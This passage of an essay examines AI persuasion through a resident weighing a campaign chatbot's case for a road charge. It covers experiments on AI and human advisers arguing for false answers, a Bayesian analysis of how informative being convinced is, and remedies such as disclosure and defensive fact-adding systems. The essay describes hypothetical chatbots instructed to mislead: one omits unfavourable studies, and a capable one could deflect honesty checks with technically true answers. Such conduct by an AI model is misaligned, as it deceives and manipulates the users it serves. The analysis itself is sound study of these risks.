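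Jones and colleagues also tried replacing the conversation with a single line that gave the adviser's answer without reasons. The line persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% for the conversation, but a good record made both more persuasive. The participants may simply have learned whether the adviser's answers were worth following, as Kant's neighbours learned to use him as a clock. That would be reliance, which doesn't require believing that the adviser means well.

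The human advisers were other participants, who had answered the questions themselves before the researchers assigned them a side. They were about as persuasive when arguing for their own answer (50%) as when arguing against it (48%). Advisers who argued against their own answer had both the highest and the lowest success rates, persuading 74% of people when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. So a listener could gain something from an adviser who argued for the true answer, but whether the adviser believed it made no visible difference.

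Participants were also poor at working out *why* an adviser was unreliable. In the first experiment, those whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row rated honest errors (5.7 on a seven-point scale) about as likely as instructions to mislead them (5.9). The difference would matter to the resident, because an ignorant chatbot might err in either direction, whereas one instructed to mislead her would err in the campaign's favour.

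What people already knew did protect them. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when people were only 50% confident in their answers, arguing for the truth gave an AI adviser almost no advantage over arguing for a falsehood. At 90% confidence the advantage was about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confidently right were hard to talk out of their answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also slightly harder to persuade. That counts a little against Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users may be *more* vulnerable to AI, although Maynard was mostly thinking of people who use it daily over long periods.

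Most participants were psychology students answering puzzles with nothing at stake, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. The researchers also chose questions that participants initially got wrong half the time, so a participant's disagreement with the adviser was a poor sign that the adviser was mistaken. People might catch more errors in ordinary life, but they also rarely learn the right answer within minutes. The resident will see traffic counts from her own city only after the vote, and only if the charge passes, so she is more like the participants who got no feedback.

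### When being convinced stops being evidence

Suppose the chatbot sends the resident a long argument about how drivers respond to prices. She can't check each step, but she finds it convincing. She can weigh that reaction by the same rule she would apply to a source's statements, if she has some idea how often arguments for true conclusions convince her and how often arguments for false ones do.

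Suppose an ordinary arguer can make a true conclusion convincing to her 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. If she starts with even odds, then after being convinced her probability should be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75.$$

Now suppose a much better arguer can make true conclusions convincing 95% of the time and false ones 90% of the time. Her probability should then rise only to about 0.51.

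| | Ordinary arguer | Much better arguer |
|---|---|---|
| Convinces her when the conclusion is true | 60% | 95% |
| Convinces her when it is false | 20% | 90% |
| Her probability after a convincing argument | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Her probability after an unconvincing argument | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share of all arguments that convince her | 40% | 92.5% |

An unconvincing argument is as informative as before, but the better arguer rarely produces one. A reader would need about twenty independent, convincing arguments from the better arguer to learn as much as she would from one convincing argument by the ordinary arguer.

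The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues gives a rough idea of the real rates. In the final conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If someone starts at even odds, being persuaded by GPT-5 should raise her probability that the answer is correct to only 0.55. The human advisers' rates were 65% and 33%, which gives 0.66. The difference between GPT-5 and the human advisers could be due to chance, and other questions would give other rates. But if these figures are roughly right, a person who changed her mind after talking with GPT-5 learned very little about which answer was correct.

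*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* expects arguers this good, but McKenna doubts that they will ever exist, because political persuasion usually has small effects and vigilance may limit how far anyone can move people. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because people's reactions are informative only if a persuader convinces them more often when it is right than when it is wrong. A clumsy persuader that convinced people 30% of the time when it was right and 29% when it was wrong would make their reactions just as uninformative as the better arguer does. The experiments on accuracy suggest that the gap between the two rates can already be small when listeners can't check the claims. Greater persuasive power would make the problem worse mainly by changing more minds for no good reason.

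The calculation applies to someone who can judge the argument only by her reaction to it. Even if the resident can't check the premises, she can give the argument a test that bad ones are less likely to pass, such as leaving it overnight and then showing it to a neighbour who opposes the charge. If arguments for true conclusions passed 70% of the time and arguments for false ones 30% of the time, a pass would raise her probability that the conclusion is true from 0.5 to 0.7, even if her first impression had been almost no evidence either way.

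### The cost of never being convinced

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a more drastic response in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He had read books by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed cosmic catastrophes, and found them convincing. Then he found the rebuttals convincing too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field where he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones, he should stop letting arguments change his mind and go with the experts.

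With the better arguer in the table, refusing to listen makes the resident only slightly less accurate. If she accepted every conclusion she found convincing and rejected the rest, she would be right 52.5% of the time, which is 2.5 percentage points better than ignoring the arguments and tossing a coin. With the ordinary arguer, the same rule would make her right 70% of the time, 20 points better than the coin. Refusing to listen therefore makes sense only when being convinced is almost no evidence that a conclusion is true.

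Real refusals can do more harm than that, because people keep the view they already had instead of tossing a coin, and they may have got that view from arguments no better than the new one. If the people in the conspiracy experiments had refused to consider any strong argument from a machine, they would have gone on thinking the Moon landing was a hoax. Alexander himself was glad that some people don't adopt his policy, since they are the ones who notice when something everyone accepts is wrong. Experts also can't make the resident's value judgements for her.

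If the resident adopts Alexander's policy, she also has to apply it to arguments she likes. Otherwise she might dismiss the chatbot's case as clever persuasion, then forward an equally clever message against the charge to her neighbours. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that such systems could intensify *motivated reasoning*, in which people reach the conclusions they want.

### Conclusions that nobody understands

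Even if machines argued only for true conclusions, people might lose something by accepting them. McKenna develops this worry from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, where Mill wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill thought people who can't answer the other side, or don't know what it is, have no grounds for preferring their own.

McKenna finds this too demanding as a rule for individuals. The resident can reasonably hold a view about vaccines without being able to list every argument against it, as long as somebody else can. The Millian argument is about what happens if nobody can. Until recently, somebody had to read a large body of research to summarise it. An AI system can now produce a summary without anybody reading the originals. If the council, both campaigns and the local paper all worked from such summaries, the whole city might know that "studies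 favour the charge" while no one could explain why or recognise a case in which the studies didn't apply. In time, people might also lose the ability to construct and assess arguments. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, likewise treat AI as a threat to humanity's collective ability to reason well and form accurate beliefs.

McKenna is undecided about the argument. Imagining such a future is much easier than giving the steps that lead to it. People might go on arguing and reading for themselves even though a machine could do it for them. McKenna endorses only the claim that quick summaries massively change how people relate to human knowledge, and thinks that nobody can yet predict the results, just as nobody could have when writing began.

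Maynard suggests that people ask chatbots for facts but also ask them whether an argument is good or a source is trustworthy, and so hand over the judgement they would need to check the answers. Whether this weakens their judgement is uncertain. Maynard cites a survey of 666 people in which more frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but acknowledges that poor critical thinkers may be more drawn to AI.

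### What each remedy gives back

A link for every figure would let the resident rely on a transport department instead of the chatbot. She could check whether the studies exist and whether the chatbot describes them correctly. But even accurate links would not show her the seven studies the chatbot left out.

To learn what is missing, she could ask for the best case against the charge. The campaign's chatbot might give her a fair one, but the campaign might have instructed it to give a weak one, so she would do better to ask another system or the opposing campaign. Two separate one-sided cases can cancel out, so she would learn more if each side had to answer the other. She would also know what the other side thinks, which would help with Mill's worry.

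An easier method is for the user to ask the chatbot whether she would change her mind if she looked into the subject for a day. Tarsney takes this idea from work by the researcher Owain Evans and colleagues. If the chatbot had left out seven unfavourable studies, an honest answer would be yes. Tarsney thinks the method is useful but not enough, because many people wouldn't think to ask, and a capable system could discourage the question or give a misleading answer without saying anything false.

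Disclosing who set the chatbot's goal gives the listener a reason to be suspicious again. Maynard describes research in which people become more critical once they recognise an attempt to persuade them, though the experiments on warning people about AI persuasion had mixed results. If a notice states only that the campaign pays for the messages, the resident still has to work out what the chatbot has been told to do. A plainer notice would be "This system has instructions to win your vote."

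Tarsney proposes going further, with "extreme transparency". Anyone who published AI-generated content would have to disclose the exact version of the model, the instructions that produced the text, and the model's full output before anyone edited it. The instructions would help the resident most. They would show her that the chatbot was told to argue for the charge. They would also include the campaign's page of facts, which lists all ten studies, so she could see that the chatbot had picked three.

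Few voters would read a page of instructions, but a journalist or another AI system might. Enforcement is harder. Tarsney doubts that a short message could carry a hidden mark containing all this information, and prefers to have AI companies keep records that investigators could compare with published text. That could work while a few companies control the capable models, but a campaign that ran a freely available model on its own computers could publish different instructions from the ones it used.

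Tarsney also proposes *defensive systems*, AIs trained to spot misleading statements and add the missing context. Under the chatbot's message about three studies, such a system might add a note that seven others found no benefit. People couldn't do this work by hand. Tarsney estimates that properly testing how far a single model misleads its users would take thousands of hours, and campaigns can easily make their own versions of a model. A defensive system could be trained using a smaller number of careful studies, and rewarded for notes that moved people towards the views they reach after long inquiry.

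A note like this would give the resident the omitted evidence and quick feedback on the chatbot's record, both of which she lacks. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed such feedback before they became more sceptical of a bad adviser. But their feedback came from researchers who knew the right answers, while the resident would have to rely on one AI system to correct another. She would also want to know who had set the defensive system's goal. Tarsney accepts this concern, and would support making such systems compulsory only with very strong assurances that their training was politically neutral. Otherwise, charities or other organisations could offer them as browser plug-ins. The resident would still be relying on a machine, but one that many people use and outsiders could test over years, rather than one that a campaign set up for a single vote.

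None of this makes the resident better at arguing. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025), a position paper by Elena Musi and colleagues, proposes that developers design language models to exercise people's critical thinking instead of replacing it. Such a system might prompt the resident to explain why she thinks the charge is unfair, point out a gap in her answer and let her try again. She might still oppose the charge, but she would be able to explain why and say what would change her mind. A public library or an election office might have reason to pay for such a system, but a campaign has little.
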